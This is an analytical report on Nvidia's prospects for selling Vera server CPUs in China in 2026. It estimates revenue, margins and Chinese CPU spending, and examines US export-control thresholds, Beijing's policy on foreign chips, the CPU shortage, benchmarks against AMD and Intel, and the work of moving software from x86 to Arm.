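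### What $1 billion in sales would have required

To earn $1 billion in revenue, Nvidia would have had to sell 50,000 processors at $20,000 each, about 83 times as many as in the planned trial. To sell that many between August 2026 and the end of January 2027, it would have had to sell more than 8,000 a month, roughly 14 times the number in the trial.

Alternatively, Nvidia could have sold 100 full racks at $10 million each. The racks would contain only 25,600 processors, because about half of their price is for memory and other hardware.

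China's server market is large enough to absorb the 50,000 Vera chips, which would go into 25,000 two-processor servers. In 2025, manufacturers shipped 1.423 million "non-IA" servers there, according to gmt8press' *Huakun Zhenyu* (2026). The term normally means servers whose chips do not use Intel's architecture. The Vera servers would equal less than 2% of those shipments. However, the shipment count does not show how many buyers of those servers would have paid $40,000 for a server's processors.

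### How much China spends on server CPUs

China probably spent about $11 billion on server CPUs in 2026. That estimate starts from the size of the world market. *Global Semis*, a report by the research firm Bernstein (Dai, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026), put the market at $37 billion in 2025 and forecast $223 billion in 2030, which requires average growth of about 43% a year. At that rate, the market would have been worth $53 billion in 2026.

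China's share of this has to be estimated from its share of all server revenue. In June 2025, IDC (2025) expected China to account for more than 21% of that year's world server revenue. Applying 21% to $53 billion gives about $11 billion. The estimate for 2026 changes little with the choice of forecast. Bernstein's pessimistic case, in which the market reaches $137 billion in 2030, implies about $10 billion for China in 2026, and its optimistic case, in which it reaches $330 billion, implies about $12 billion.

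The 21% is a bigger source of uncertainty because it covers whole servers, including AI servers, in which GPUs account for most of the cost. The United States bought many AI servers, which raised its share of server revenue to almost 62%, so China's share of CPU spending alone could well be above 21%. But Dai and colleagues don't expect China's market for x86 server CPUs to grow faster than the world's until 2028, so China's growth before then may be slower than 43% a year.

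The same method gives Chinese spending of $7.8 billion for 2025, and a rough check against company accounts suggests this is believable. Intel earned about $16.9 billion from server hardware that year, and China provides more than 20% of its total revenue, according to TrendForce's *Intel, AMD Reportedly Sign Long-Term Server CPU Deals with Chinese Customers* (2026). If Intel's server business depends on China to the same degree, it earned about $3.4 billion there. Hygon (2026), a Chinese designer of x86 server CPUs, reported 2025 revenue of 14.4 billion yuan, or about $2 billion, though this includes AI accelerators. The two companies account for around $5 billion, before any sales by AMD, Huawei or smaller suppliers.

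Rising prices account for part of the growth since then. IDC expected worldwide server revenue to rise by 54% in 2026 but the number of servers by only about 12%. A source in Reuters' July 2026 article *Intel, AMD sign server CPU deals with Chinese firms* said the prices of some CPUs in China had risen by more than 40% since the start of the year. An $11 billion market in 2026 may therefore not have included many more processors than a $7.8 billion market in 2025.

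Cloud and internet companies were Vera's most likely customers, but their purchases are harder to estimate. Alibaba and Tencent buy server CPUs from Intel and AMD, RTÉ reported. So does ByteDance, which faced price increases of 10% to 35% from one quarter to the next, according to *ByteDance Developing Custom CPU Chips to Support Agentic AI Rollout*. Neither article gives purchase volumes. If such companies account for half of Chinese spending, they spent about $5.5 billion on server CPUs in 2026. That share is an assumption, and estimates based on it would change in proportion.

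IDC's figure is also for servers in China, while one of Reuters' sources said Chinese clients would first install Vera in their data centres abroad. Those foreign sites add to the companies' CPU budgets, but if Nvidia had sold Vera only for those sites, it would have been competing for much less than $5.5 billion.

### Low, middle and high cases

The three cases below cover the first twelve months of sales, starting in August 2026. They assume a price of $20,000 per processor and no revenue for Nvidia from memory or other server parts.

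In the low case, three Chinese companies each buy only one trial batch of 600 processors. Vera wins 5% of the $5.5 billion that cloud and internet companies spend on CPUs in the middle case, and 20% in the high case. The table compares these cases with the projected $18 billion a year in lost H20 sales and with Nvidia's expected fiscal 2027 revenue of about $424 billion. That total consists of three reported quarters and the company's $130 billion forecast for the fourth, as given in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

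| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera processors sold | 1,800 | 13,750 | 55,000 |
| Revenue | $36m | $275m | $1.1bn |
| Compared with lost H20 revenue | 0.2% | 1.5% | 6.1% |
| Compared with Nvidia's total revenue | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.26% |

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, or almost $1.3 billion a day. At that rate, it took in as much as the low case in about 40 minutes, the middle case in five hours and the high case in less than a day.

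If Chinese customers bought only full racks and Nvidia kept the whole price, revenue would be about $70 million in the low case, $540 million in the middle case and $2.1 billion in the high case. The high case would equal 12% of the $18 billion in lost H20 revenue. Even with a monopoly, Vera could not have replaced the H20 in 2026, because China's estimated spending on all server CPUs is less than $18 billion.

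The evidence available in June suggested sales somewhere between the low and middle cases. Reuters had found interest and a planned trial but no completed order. Server customers have also been slow to change suppliers. AMD had about 5% of the world market in 2019 and took until 2025 to pass 20%, according to UBS figures cited by RTÉ, even though its chips run the same x86 software as Intel's. In the high case, Vera would make a similar gain in a year with a different architecture. All Arm-based data centre CPUs together have only about 20% of the world market in 2026, according to TechInsights figures in Nikkei Asia's *Why CPUs are now at the center of the AI race*.

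By July, Chinese server customers were also committing some of their spending to Intel and AMD. Reuters reported that the two companies were signing agreements with them that typically fixed the volume, though not the price, for about a year. This left those customers with less money for Vera.

Nvidia's worldwide forecast is the best argument for a higher estimate. The company expects $20 billion in CPU revenue in fiscal 2027, which would be 38% of a $53 billion world market. The same share of the Chinese market would bring in more than $4 billion.

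But Nvidia's advantage is greatest among customers who already buy its GPU systems. ServeTheHome describes the CPU racks as a way for those customers to expand only their CPU capacity. Chinese companies could not buy Vera Rubin systems for data centres in China, so they had less reason to choose the matching CPU.

A billion-dollar business looks much more realistic over a longer period. If Bernstein's main forecast is right and China keeps a 21% share, the country will spend about $47 billion on server CPUs in 2030. Vera and its successors would need only about 2% of that spending to earn $1 billion a year. But Nvidia would have to stay in the market until then, while Chinese suppliers improved their own chips.

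### Profit on each sale

The value of these sales to Nvidia's shareholders would depend on the profit margin. Nvidia's company-wide gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026. At that margin, the high case would leave about $820 million after production costs. Hygon's margin on its processors fell by almost six percentage points in 2025, to 57.8%, because materials, packaging and testing had become more expensive. At Hygon's margin, the same sales would leave about $640 million.

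Hygon is an imperfect guide because it is a much smaller company and its figure includes accelerators. But there are reasons to expect a lower margin on Vera than on Nvidia's GPUs. CPU buyers have more suppliers to choose from, and Nvidia makes only one version of Vera. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia will only produce one 88 core Vera CPU model*, the chip has 91 physical cores, including three spares, and Nvidia has to scrap any chip with fewer than 88 working cores. Nvidia avoids the cost of sorting chips by model but cannot sell the weaker ones at a lower price.

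Selling racks could reduce the margin further. Suppose Nvidia makes $15,000 on a $20,000 processor, a margin of 75%. If it also sells $19,000 of memory and other parts with each processor at a 20% margin, it makes another $3,800. Revenue per processor almost doubles, but the overall margin falls to 48%. Rack sales would therefore bring Nvidia closer to a billion dollars of revenue but add much less to its profit.

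Still, Nvidia might keep more of each dollar of Vera sales in China than it would have kept from the H200. After production costs and the 25% US charge, it could have been left with only 50% of H200 revenue. If no such charge applied to Vera, Nvidia would keep more than 50% even if its margin on Vera were only as high as Hygon's.

### How much of the revenue would have been new

Incremental revenue is revenue a company would not otherwise have earned. In a shortage, it can be much smaller than the revenue from a new customer. If Nvidia has 100 processors and other buyers want all of them, selling 20 to China leaves its total revenue unchanged, because the revenue from China replaces an equal amount from other buyers.

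Vera's situation was close to this, given the long shortage Huang expected. In February, Wong and Patel wrote that leading AI laboratories were running out of CPUs for reinforcement learning and were competing with cloud companies for ordinary x86 servers. A laboratory in that position would probably have bought processors that Nvidia did not send to China.

If 80% of the chips in each case would otherwise have gone to other buyers at the same price, sales to China would have added about $7 million, $55 million or $220 million to Nvidia's revenue. The 80% is illustrative, and the real share could have been higher given the scarcity Huang described.

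Diverting Vera chips to China could even have reduced Nvidia's revenue. Tom's Hardware describes supplying Vera Rubin systems as the CPU's main purpose. Because Nvidia makes only one model, any Vera in a Chinese server could have gone into one of those systems instead. If Vera were the part in shortest supply, each one sent to China would hold up the sale of two GPUs. To avoid this, Nvidia would presumably have supplied its GPU systems first and sold the remaining chips as standalone CPUs.

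Sales to China could still have added to the total in three ways. First, Chinese customers might have paid more. If they had paid $22,000 for chips that others would have bought at $20,000, Nvidia would have received an extra $110 million in the high case. Almost all of that would be profit, because the chips cost the same to make whoever buys them. The sharp rise in Chinese CPU prices makes such a premium conceivable, though Reuters did not report that Nvidia asked for one.

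Other buyers might also have waited. If a laboratory received its processors in March instead of December because a Chinese customer was supplied first, Nvidia would eventually earn revenue from both. Firm Chinese orders could have persuaded Nvidia to reserve more manufacturing capacity, but supply would have taken time to increase, so this would have helped later sales more than those in the first year.

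Having other buyers also made the Chinese business safer. If either government had stopped Vera sales in China, Nvidia could have sold the same chips elsewhere, whereas it had few other buyers for the H20. While the shortage lasted, Nvidia had little to gain or lose from its plan to sell Vera in China.

### Keeping Chinese customers for later GPU sales

Nvidia may have had a bigger reason than direct revenue for offering Vera in China. XTB argued in a note that CPUs let the company keep its exposure to the Chinese market through less restricted products. When a cloud company runs Vera servers, its engineers stay familiar with Nvidia's hardware and its buyers stay in touch with Nvidia's sales staff. Nvidia would not have to rebuild those connections if GPU sales became possible again. The servers also need networking equipment, which Nvidia sells.

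These customers had been very valuable to Nvidia. It shipped about 2.2 million AI accelerator cards in China in 2025, 55% of the total, according to IDC data reported by Pan and Chen (2026). ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips that year than any other Chinese company, according to Liu's *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia*.

A small effect on later GPU sales could matter as much as the CPU revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reported that Bernstein's analysts thought Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI GPU market could fall to about 8%, from 66% in 2024. Using Huang's estimate of a $50 billion market, an 8% share would be worth $4 billion a year. If selling Vera had raised Nvidia's chance of keeping that business by five percentage points, the expected gain would have been $200 million a year, not far below the middle case for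 Vera. The gain could also recur for many years, unlike first-year CPU sales.

The five points are hypothetical, and there is good reason to doubt the effect would have been that large, because Beijing was holding up the H200 even though Chinese companies had ordered it. Better relations with ByteDance or Alibaba would not have removed that obstacle.

Vera was also not Nvidia's only remaining connection to its Chinese customers. Companies that had installed hundreds of thousands of Nvidia cards would need its software and support for years, whether or not they bought its CPUs. Vera's strategic benefit would have come mainly later, as those cards wore out and engineers moved their work to Chinese chips. It would have helped Nvidia keep customers then only if Chinese companies used it widely in their everyday operations, since a few hundred test servers abroad would have made little difference.

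## Could Washington or Beijing block the sales?

Either government could have blocked Vera sales to Chinese customers, but in June 2026 neither had a published rule that clearly did so. Vera's computing power is well below the level at which the United States requires an export licence for AI chips. China kept foreign CPUs out of government computers but let its private cloud companies buy them. The greater risk was that either government would issue orders to individual companies, as both had already done with Nvidia's GPUs.

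### How US rules define an AI chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, identifies AI chips mainly by their performance. The definition, listed as 3A090, appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It applies to any chip with "digital processing units", which includes CPUs. A note gives ten examples of such chips, including GPUs but not CPUs, though its wording allows for other types.

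The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. It counts multiply-accumulate operations, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. This is the basic step in multiplying matrices. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bits per number

If a chip can work with numbers of different lengths, its highest TPP counts. A data centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. Between 1,600 and 4,800, whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip below 1,600 is outside these limits whatever its density.

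Nvidia doesn't list a TPP in Vera's datasheet, but the specifications allow an estimate. According to Nvidia, each of the 88 cores has six 128-bit vector units. With 8-bit numbers, each core can do 96 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, or 8,448 for the whole chip. At an assumed clock speed of 3.5 gigahertz, Vera would perform about 30 trillion of these operations per second, for a TPP of about 470.

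Some Arm processors have matrix instructions that double the number of operations per cycle. If all of Vera's vector units can run them at full speed, its TPP would be about 950. To reach 1,600, the chip would then have to run at 5.9 gigahertz on all cores, far faster than server CPUs normally run.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Position under the 3A090 limits |
|---|---|---|
| Vera | 470 to 950 (estimate) | Below all of them |
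| H20 | 2,370 | Just below them, given its density |
| H200 | 15,800 | Far above them |

BIS also controls high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI accelerators use. Vera has a different type, LPDDR5X, which comes on separate modules.

### Other US controls that could apply to Vera

Vera probably belongs in a lower category, 3A991.p. According to Berkeley Lab's summary of the October 2022 rules, this covers chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second or exchange at least 150 gigabytes per second with chips other than memory. Vera exceeds both figures. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists the matching category for computers, 4A994.l, as subject only to anti-terrorism controls. These controls restrict exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea but generally do not require a licence for exports to China.

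BIS's rule *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires an exporter to get a licence for chips in the lower category if it knows that they are going into a supercomputer in China. BIS normally refuses such applications.

US rules define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit calculations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. Under the same assumptions as above, one Vera can perform about 7.4 trillion 64-bit calculations per second, so it would take about 13,500 of them, or 53 full racks, to reach the 64-bit threshold.

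The planned trial involved 600 chips. But 13,500 chips is almost exactly the number Nvidia would sell to all its Chinese customers in the middle case for Vera's first year, so a billion-dollar business could plausibly include a cluster of that size. GPUs in the same system also count towards the total, so a Chinese company adding CPUs to a large GPU cluster could reach the limit with far fewer Veras. It is less clear when a commercial data centre counts as a single system.

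An older control on high-performance computers, which BIS revised in 2023, might also cover the full rack. It uses a different formula, based on 64-bit performance, with a threshold of 70. A server with two Veras would score less than 15. A rack of 256 Veras would score far over 70 if BIS treated it as one computer, but the formula does not add up processors connected only by an ordinary network.

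Suppliers need a licence to sell almost any American chip to customers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names companies the department considers a security risk. In 2023 it added Inspur, one of China's largest server manufacturers. Nvidia could therefore be free to sell Vera to a Chinese cloud company but still need a licence to supply that company's chosen server manufacturer.

The least certain point is whether the H20 order of April 2025 applies to Vera. According to Nvidia's summary, the order also covered other chips with the same memory or interconnect bandwidth as the H20. Vera has much less memory bandwidth, at 1.2 terabytes per second against the H20's 4. But its link to a GPU or a second Vera runs at 1.8 terabytes per second, twice the speed of the H20's link to other GPUs, so the order could cover Vera if Nvidia's summary is read literally.

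The government probably didn't intend this, since it was concerned about GPUs in Chinese supercomputers. The order, which Nvidia has not published, may also define interconnect bandwidth more narrowly. Nvidia's offer of deliveries from August suggests that the company thought Vera needed no licence or expected to get one quickly. It could have asked BIS, since exporters can request an official classification or advice on whether a particular sale needs a licence.

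This helps explain why press reports disagreed in June. TechDefused wrote that CPUs were not under the same export restrictions as GPUs, while The Next Web found it unclear whether an advanced CPU like Vera needed a licence. TechDefused was right about the performance limits. The Next Web was also right to be cautious, because the need for a licence can depend on the buyer, the use and orders the government has not made public.

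### The US guidance of 31 May

Twelve days before the Reuters story, Commerce issued guidance on AI chips for Chinese companies' operations abroad. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters needed a licence to supply these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to another country. The requirement therefore covered, for example, a Chinese internet company's data centre in Malaysia.

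The requirement dated from November 2023, but two later changes made its status uncertain, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule introduced a worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips and absorbed the older one for Chinese companies abroad. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Exporters could then argue that the older requirement had lapsed with it.

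Press reports called this a loophole. Tom's Hardware cited a claim that Chinese companies had used it to acquire hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips, but NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* said it was unclear how many had been exported. BIS presented the guidance as confirmation of a rule already in force. The guidance also allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using and servicing chips they already had, until further notice.

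The guidance does not cover standalone Vera CPUs. It applies to chips that meet the 3A090 limits and equipment that contains them, which includes Vera Rubin systems but not CPU-only servers. A Chinese company would therefore need a licence to put a Vera Rubin system in a data centre abroad. NTD's examples, Nvidia's Rubin and Blackwell and AMD's MI350x, were all AI accelerators.

It could still have reduced demand for Vera indirectly. Nvidia designed the CPU racks to stand near its GPU systems, and Chinese companies could no longer count on buying more of those systems for their sites abroad. They could rent GPUs from foreign cloud operators instead, but in November 2026 new Commerce rules and Nvidia's own conditions for its cloud customers made that option less certain (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*; Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing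 strict limits*).

### Beijing's policy on foreign chips

Reuters reported that Chinese officials held back the H200 to help domestic suppliers. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026), which also relies on Reuters' reporting, adds that officials feared the chips might be tampered with in the United States, where they had to go before delivery.

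The fear of tampering should matter less for Vera, because Nvidia has no reason to send the chip through the United States if it needs no licence. However, Chinese officials had also raised security concerns about Nvidia chips that did not pass through the United States. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors.

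CPUs are even more exposed to this kind of suspicion because they run a server's operating system and handle nearly everything that passes through the server. In October 2024, the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry group with close ties to the government, called for a security review of Intel's products.

Beijing had already restricted foreign CPUs in the public sector. In procurement guidelines issued in December 2023, the finance and industry ministries told government bodies above township level to require "safe and reliable" processors. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that the approved list contained 18 processors, all from Chinese companies. This excluded Intel and AMD from much of the government market, and Vera would face the same obstacle.

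The restrictions then spread to some state-owned companies. In April 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told China's largest telecom carriers to replace foreign processors in their networks by 2027. The carriers also run large cloud businesses, so the order brought Beijing's CPU policy closer to the market Nvidia hoped to enter.

Beijing's rules for AI data centres were stricter but concerned AI chips rather than CPUs. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them. Digital Citizen's *Nvidia Looks to Vera CPUs as China GPU Restrictions Continue* also describes Beijing as pushing companies away from Nvidia's GPUs in some data centres. Neither report mentions a ban on foreign CPUs.

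Private companies in China could still buy foreign CPUs in the summer of 2026. Intel and AMD were signing year-long supply agreements with Chinese server customers in July, which they could hardly have done if Beijing had told those customers to stop buying foreign processors. Vera was also a foreign CPU, but Beijing was trying harder to replace Nvidia than any other company.

### Why customers planned to test Vera abroad

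Chinese clients planned to test Vera first in their data centres abroad, according to Reuters, which did not report why. Tom's Hardware suggested that putting American chips in data centres in China would draw the attention of Chinese officials. This is plausible, since the H200 was stuck for that reason, and a chip that never enters China doesn't have to pass Chinese customs.

US rules are a less likely explanation. Moving abroad made approval harder for AI chips. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews applications to send an H200 to a customer in China case by case, but normally refuses them if the chip is for a Chinese company's data centre elsewhere. The supercomputer rule applies only to machines in China, but 600 CPUs are too few to make a supercomputer.

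Chinese companies may also have had a technical reason for testing Vera abroad. Another Reuters source mentioned the difficulty of moving work they had built around domestic AI chips. Foreign data centres were more likely to have Nvidia GPUs and software that already worked with them, so engineers could test Vera there with fewer other changes. Both explanations could be true. A successful trial abroad might bring Vera closer to the much larger market inside China if companies were only looking for a convenient place to test it, but not if they were avoiding Beijing's attention.

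The overseas plan also affects what counts as China revenue. Because Nvidia goes by the headquarters of its direct customer, the answer depends on who supplies the server, not on where it stands:

| How a Chinese company gets Vera for a site in Malaysia | Where Nvidia would count the revenue |
|---|---|
| It buys the chips or racks from Nvidia | China |
| It buys servers from Supermicro or Dell | United States |
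| It buys servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer | Taiwan |
| It rents servers from a Singaporean cloud operator that bought them from Nvidia | Other countries |

The trial was to use two-processor servers, which usually come from manufacturers, so Nvidia might have counted none of its revenue as Chinese.

Nvidia's Singapore figures would not have revealed such sales either, when it still reported revenue by billing location. Fortune (2025) reported that customers billed in Singapore accounted for $10.1 billion of revenue in the quarter to July 2025, compared with $2.8 billion for China. Nvidia said that 99% of its "controlled data center compute revenue" billed in Singapore came from US-based customers. A similar figure would exclude Vera if it is not a controlled chip.

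Sales to Chinese customers' data centres abroad should count towards what Nvidia could earn from those customers. But they are much weaker evidence that Nvidia was regaining access to China, because Beijing would not have had to let any of those chips into the country.

### How far either government might go

CPUs were more likely than GPUs to remain available in China. Washington controls AI accelerators because they do most of the computation in training powerful models. Blocking one brand of CPU would achieve less, since CPUs do less of that computation and Chinese companies could buy them from Intel or AMD instead. Restricting all CPUs would hurt Intel, which earns more than a fifth of its revenue in China. The US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025.

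Beijing had a practical reason to tolerate the sales, because CPUs were scarce and increasingly expensive in China. Blocking Vera would have slightly worsened the shortage for companies that Beijing wanted to see compete with American AI developers.

These arguments would weaken if Vera sold well. Nvidia markets it as "the CPU for agents" and says that faster CPUs let AI systems complete more work, which makes it harder to argue that CPUs have little to do with advanced AI. A future version could also reach the existing limits. If Vera's TPP is near the top of the estimated range, a successor with 1.7 times its performance would reach 1,600, and whether it needed a licence would then depend on its density.

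The shortage could make CPU exports controversial in Washington too. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected to the H200 sales partly because every chip sold to China meant one fewer for US companies. The January 2026 rule for the H200 addresses the same concern by requiring Nvidia to certify that its exports will not delay orders from American customers. If BIS demanded this for Vera, Nvidia would struggle to comply while it had more orders than chips.

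BIS could act quickly. It can individually notify a company that sales to a particular customer need a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that the goods will end up in a supercomputer in China. The notice can be oral if BIS confirms it in writing within two working days. In April 2025, Washington stopped sales of the H20 to China with an order to Nvidia, even though the chip was just below the published performance limits.

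In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a less powerful Nvidia GPU made for China. Some of them had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips and had already begun tests with server suppliers. Vera was at an even earlier stage in June 2026.

A repeat was unlikely while Chinese companies were testing a few hundred servers abroad. It would be more likely if Nvidia sold 50,000 processors for data centres inside China, because those chips would compete directly with Hygon's and Huawei's. Beijing would also have more reason to intervene as domestic manufacturers increased their output and the shortage eased. It might not need to publish a ban, since a few large cloud companies would probably place most of the orders and officials could speak to each privately.

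## Would Chinese cloud companies buy Vera in quantity?

Chinese cloud companies would probably buy Vera in quantity only to run AI agents' code, mostly in data centres that already have Nvidia GPUs. CPUs were scarce and expensive in China for much of 2026, and Vera runs agents' code very fast. But for general computing, its total throughput is only a little higher than that of AMD's comparable chip, and most companies would first have to move their software from x86 to Arm.

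### How long the CPU shortage lasted

Intel was rationing its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server CPUs by February 2026, and customers in China faced waits of up to six months for them, according to RTÉ's *Intel, AMD notify customers in China of lengthy waits for CPUs*. Delivery of some AMD chips took eight to ten weeks.

The shortage had several causes. Intel's factories were producing too few working chips, and TSMC, which makes AMD's processors, was giving priority to AI chips. AI agents were also increasing demand. A distributor told Reuters that when memory prices began to rise, Chinese customers had bought CPUs early so that they could buy the memory before prices rose further. The demand from these early purchases might not last.

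Intel said in February that it expected supply to improve from the second quarter, but supply in China showed little sign of improving by the summer. In May, AMD called the CPU market "tight" and said demand was exceeding its forecasts, Reuters reported. In July, the prices of some server CPUs in China were rising by more than 10% a month, according to AsiaOne's *Intel, AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese clients* (2026). Intel also raised its prices that month, adding more than $1,000 to some Xeons, according to Shilov (2026) in *Intel confirms price hikes on select consumer and server CPUs*. Lee (2026) reported in *Memory and CPU supply gaps threaten server shipments in 3Q26* that Inventec, a large maker of server motherboards, expected the supply gaps to keep widening from the third quarter. At the end of October, a factory disruption threatened Intel's supply again, according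 to Hsiao (2026) in *Intel's server surge faces a supply setback as PC weakness persists*.

Vera could benefit from this if Nvidia delivered sooner than its rivals. A customer who ordered in June and received the chips in August would have waited about two months, much less than Intel's longest waits but about as long as AMD's in February. The opportunity was shrinking because Chinese customers were committing to Intel and AMD for a year, and in some cases discussing commitments of two years or more.

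In October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, worth about $35 billion, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia might fill only 5–10% of those orders. The orders are good evidence of demand for Nvidia's GPUs, which these companies' engineers have used for years, but weaker evidence that the companies would switch their servers to Nvidia's CPUs.

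### How much faster Vera is

Nvidia's claim that Vera is up to 1.8 times as fast as x86 chips comes from its own tests of sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents run code, with all of the chip's cores loaded at once. Nvidia named the rival only as "the latest x86 CPU", but Futurum's *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results* identifies it as a 128-core AMD EPYC from the Turin generation. Nvidia's *Evaluating Arm Server CPUs* (2026) says the company also compares Vera with Intel's Xeon 6 Granite Rapids.

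Michael Larabel, who runs the Linux hardware site Phoronix, ran the first outside tests of Vera. In May, Nvidia invited him to its headquarters to test the chip, according to his *NVIDIA Vera CPU Benchmarks* (2026). Nvidia limited the tests to the chip's intended uses, such as compiling code and running Python, Java and databases. He already ran these tests on other server chips, but he couldn't measure Vera's power consumption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU*.

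In July, Nvidia published estimated scores for Vera on SPEC CPU 2026, a standard set of processor benchmarks. ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA’s Vera CPU* compared them with published scores for other servers. DeepInfra, a company that runs AI models for customers, tested Vera with its own agent and with recorded customer traffic (StorageNewsletter's *Benchmark Study from DeepInfra Confirms Nvidia Vera CPU Outperforms Leading CPUs*). AMD made its own comparison in *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance*.

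| Work compared | Who produced the result | Rival | Vera's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sandboxes, all cores busy | Nvidia | AMD EPYC Turin, 128 cores | 1.8 times as fast |
| Selected Linux tests, average | Phoronix | AMD EPYC 9575F | 10–11% faster |
| Selected Linux tests, average | Phoronix | Intel Xeon 6980P | 55% faster |
| SPEC integer throughput, two chips each | Nvidia | AMD EPYC 9755, 128 cores | 3% higher |
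| Coordinating a working AI agent | DeepInfra | x86 baseline | Up to 2.2 times as fast |
| Web, Java, caching and database services, per rack | AMD, by calculation | AMD EPYC 9965, 192 cores | 58% lower |

The gap between 1.8 times and 3% is partly because Vera has fewer cores. In the SPEC comparison, two Veras with 176 cores scored 925 and two EPYCs with 256 cores scored 898. Each Vera core did about 50% more work than each EPYC core, but AMD's extra cores made up almost all of the difference.

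Something similar may apply to the sandboxes. Nvidia also describes the 1.8 figure as faster task completion. If each core finishes its task 1.8 times as fast, 88 Vera cores would complete only about 24% more tasks than 128 AMD cores. Prime Intellect, an AI company that tested Vera for reinforcement learning, found 30% more sandbox throughput per CPU, according to Futurum. The 30% figure is probably a better guide to how many x86 chips a Vera can replace.

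Even Vera's 3% lead in SPEC depends on the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, and on which AMD chip is compared. ServeTheHome found servers with the same EPYC 9755 that scored over 1,000 when their testers used AMD's own compiler. Servers with AMD's 192-core chips scored over 1,200, about 30% more than Vera. Nvidia used the same open-source compiler for both chips, which is a fairer test of the hardware, but a large buyer wouldn't necessarily run its software that way.

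In most of the Phoronix tests, Vera came close to the EPYCs but didn't beat them. A few very large wins, including one with the ClickHouse database, raised its average.

AMD's result is the weakest in the table because AMD never tested a Vera. It multiplied its measurements of Grace, Vera's predecessor, by 1.63, an average improvement from Phoronix's tests of different workloads. HotHardware's *AMD Claims 256-Core Zen 6 EPYC CPU Smokes NVIDIA Vera* described both companies' comparisons as curated. AMD's basic point is still reasonable, because a cloud provider handling millions of small, independent requests can use many slower cores just as well as a few fast ones.

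AMD's next server chip, Venice, will have up to 256 cores. Nvidia estimates that Vera is up to 1.5 times as fast per core on four agent workloads. Even if that is right, a 256-core Venice could do nearly twice as much total work as Vera. Vera's advantage will therefore increasingly depend on customers who need each task to finish quickly.

### What moving from x86 to Arm involves

To put existing software on Vera, a company that has used only x86 servers would typically go through these steps:

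1. Engineers list every program they want to move and everything it depends on, including libraries, drivers and monitoring tools. If a commercial program has no Arm version, they have to replace it or leave it on x86.
2. They recompile the company's own code for Arm. Python and Java programs can often stay as they are, but any parts written in languages such as C need Arm versions.
3. They rewrite code that uses special x86 instructions, which is common in video processing and encryption. They also look for hidden timing errors. Arm lets a chip reorder some memory operations that x86 keeps in sequence, so a faulty program that has worked for years on x86 can fail on Arm.
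4. They build each software package for both architectures and change the deployment system so that every server receives the right version.
5. They test the results, tune the slow parts and send a small share of real traffic to the new servers. If nothing goes wrong, they increase that share while keeping x86 servers as a fallback.

Nvidia has made some of this easier. Larabel found that Vera follows Arm's standard design for servers and should work with common Linux distributions. The main drivers are in Linux 7.1 and later, and the latest open-source compilers can optimise code for Vera's cores. But he tested only one system, which ran an older version of Linux that Nvidia had patched. Large Chinese cloud companies maintain their own versions of Linux, so their engineers might have to add the same patches.

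A company that already runs Arm servers has done most of this work. Alibaba introduced a 128-core Arm processor, the Yitian 710, for its own data centres in 2021, according to ITPro's *Alibaba unveils custom Arm-based server chip*. Alibaba's engineers already have Arm versions of many programs and a system for deploying them. Moving those programs to Vera would mainly require testing and tuning.

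Renting out Vera servers to the public would be harder than using them internally. A cloud company can recompile its own search engine, but its customers would have to recompile their own programs, and each would have to decide whether a faster processor was worth the work.

### Using Vera with Chinese AI chips

Vera loses one of its main advantages when a company pairs it with a Chinese AI accelerator, because its fast direct link, NVLink-C2C, is built for Nvidia's own GPUs. Nvidia describes the link as coherent, meaning the CPU and GPU can work on shared data without software having to keep separate copies in sync.

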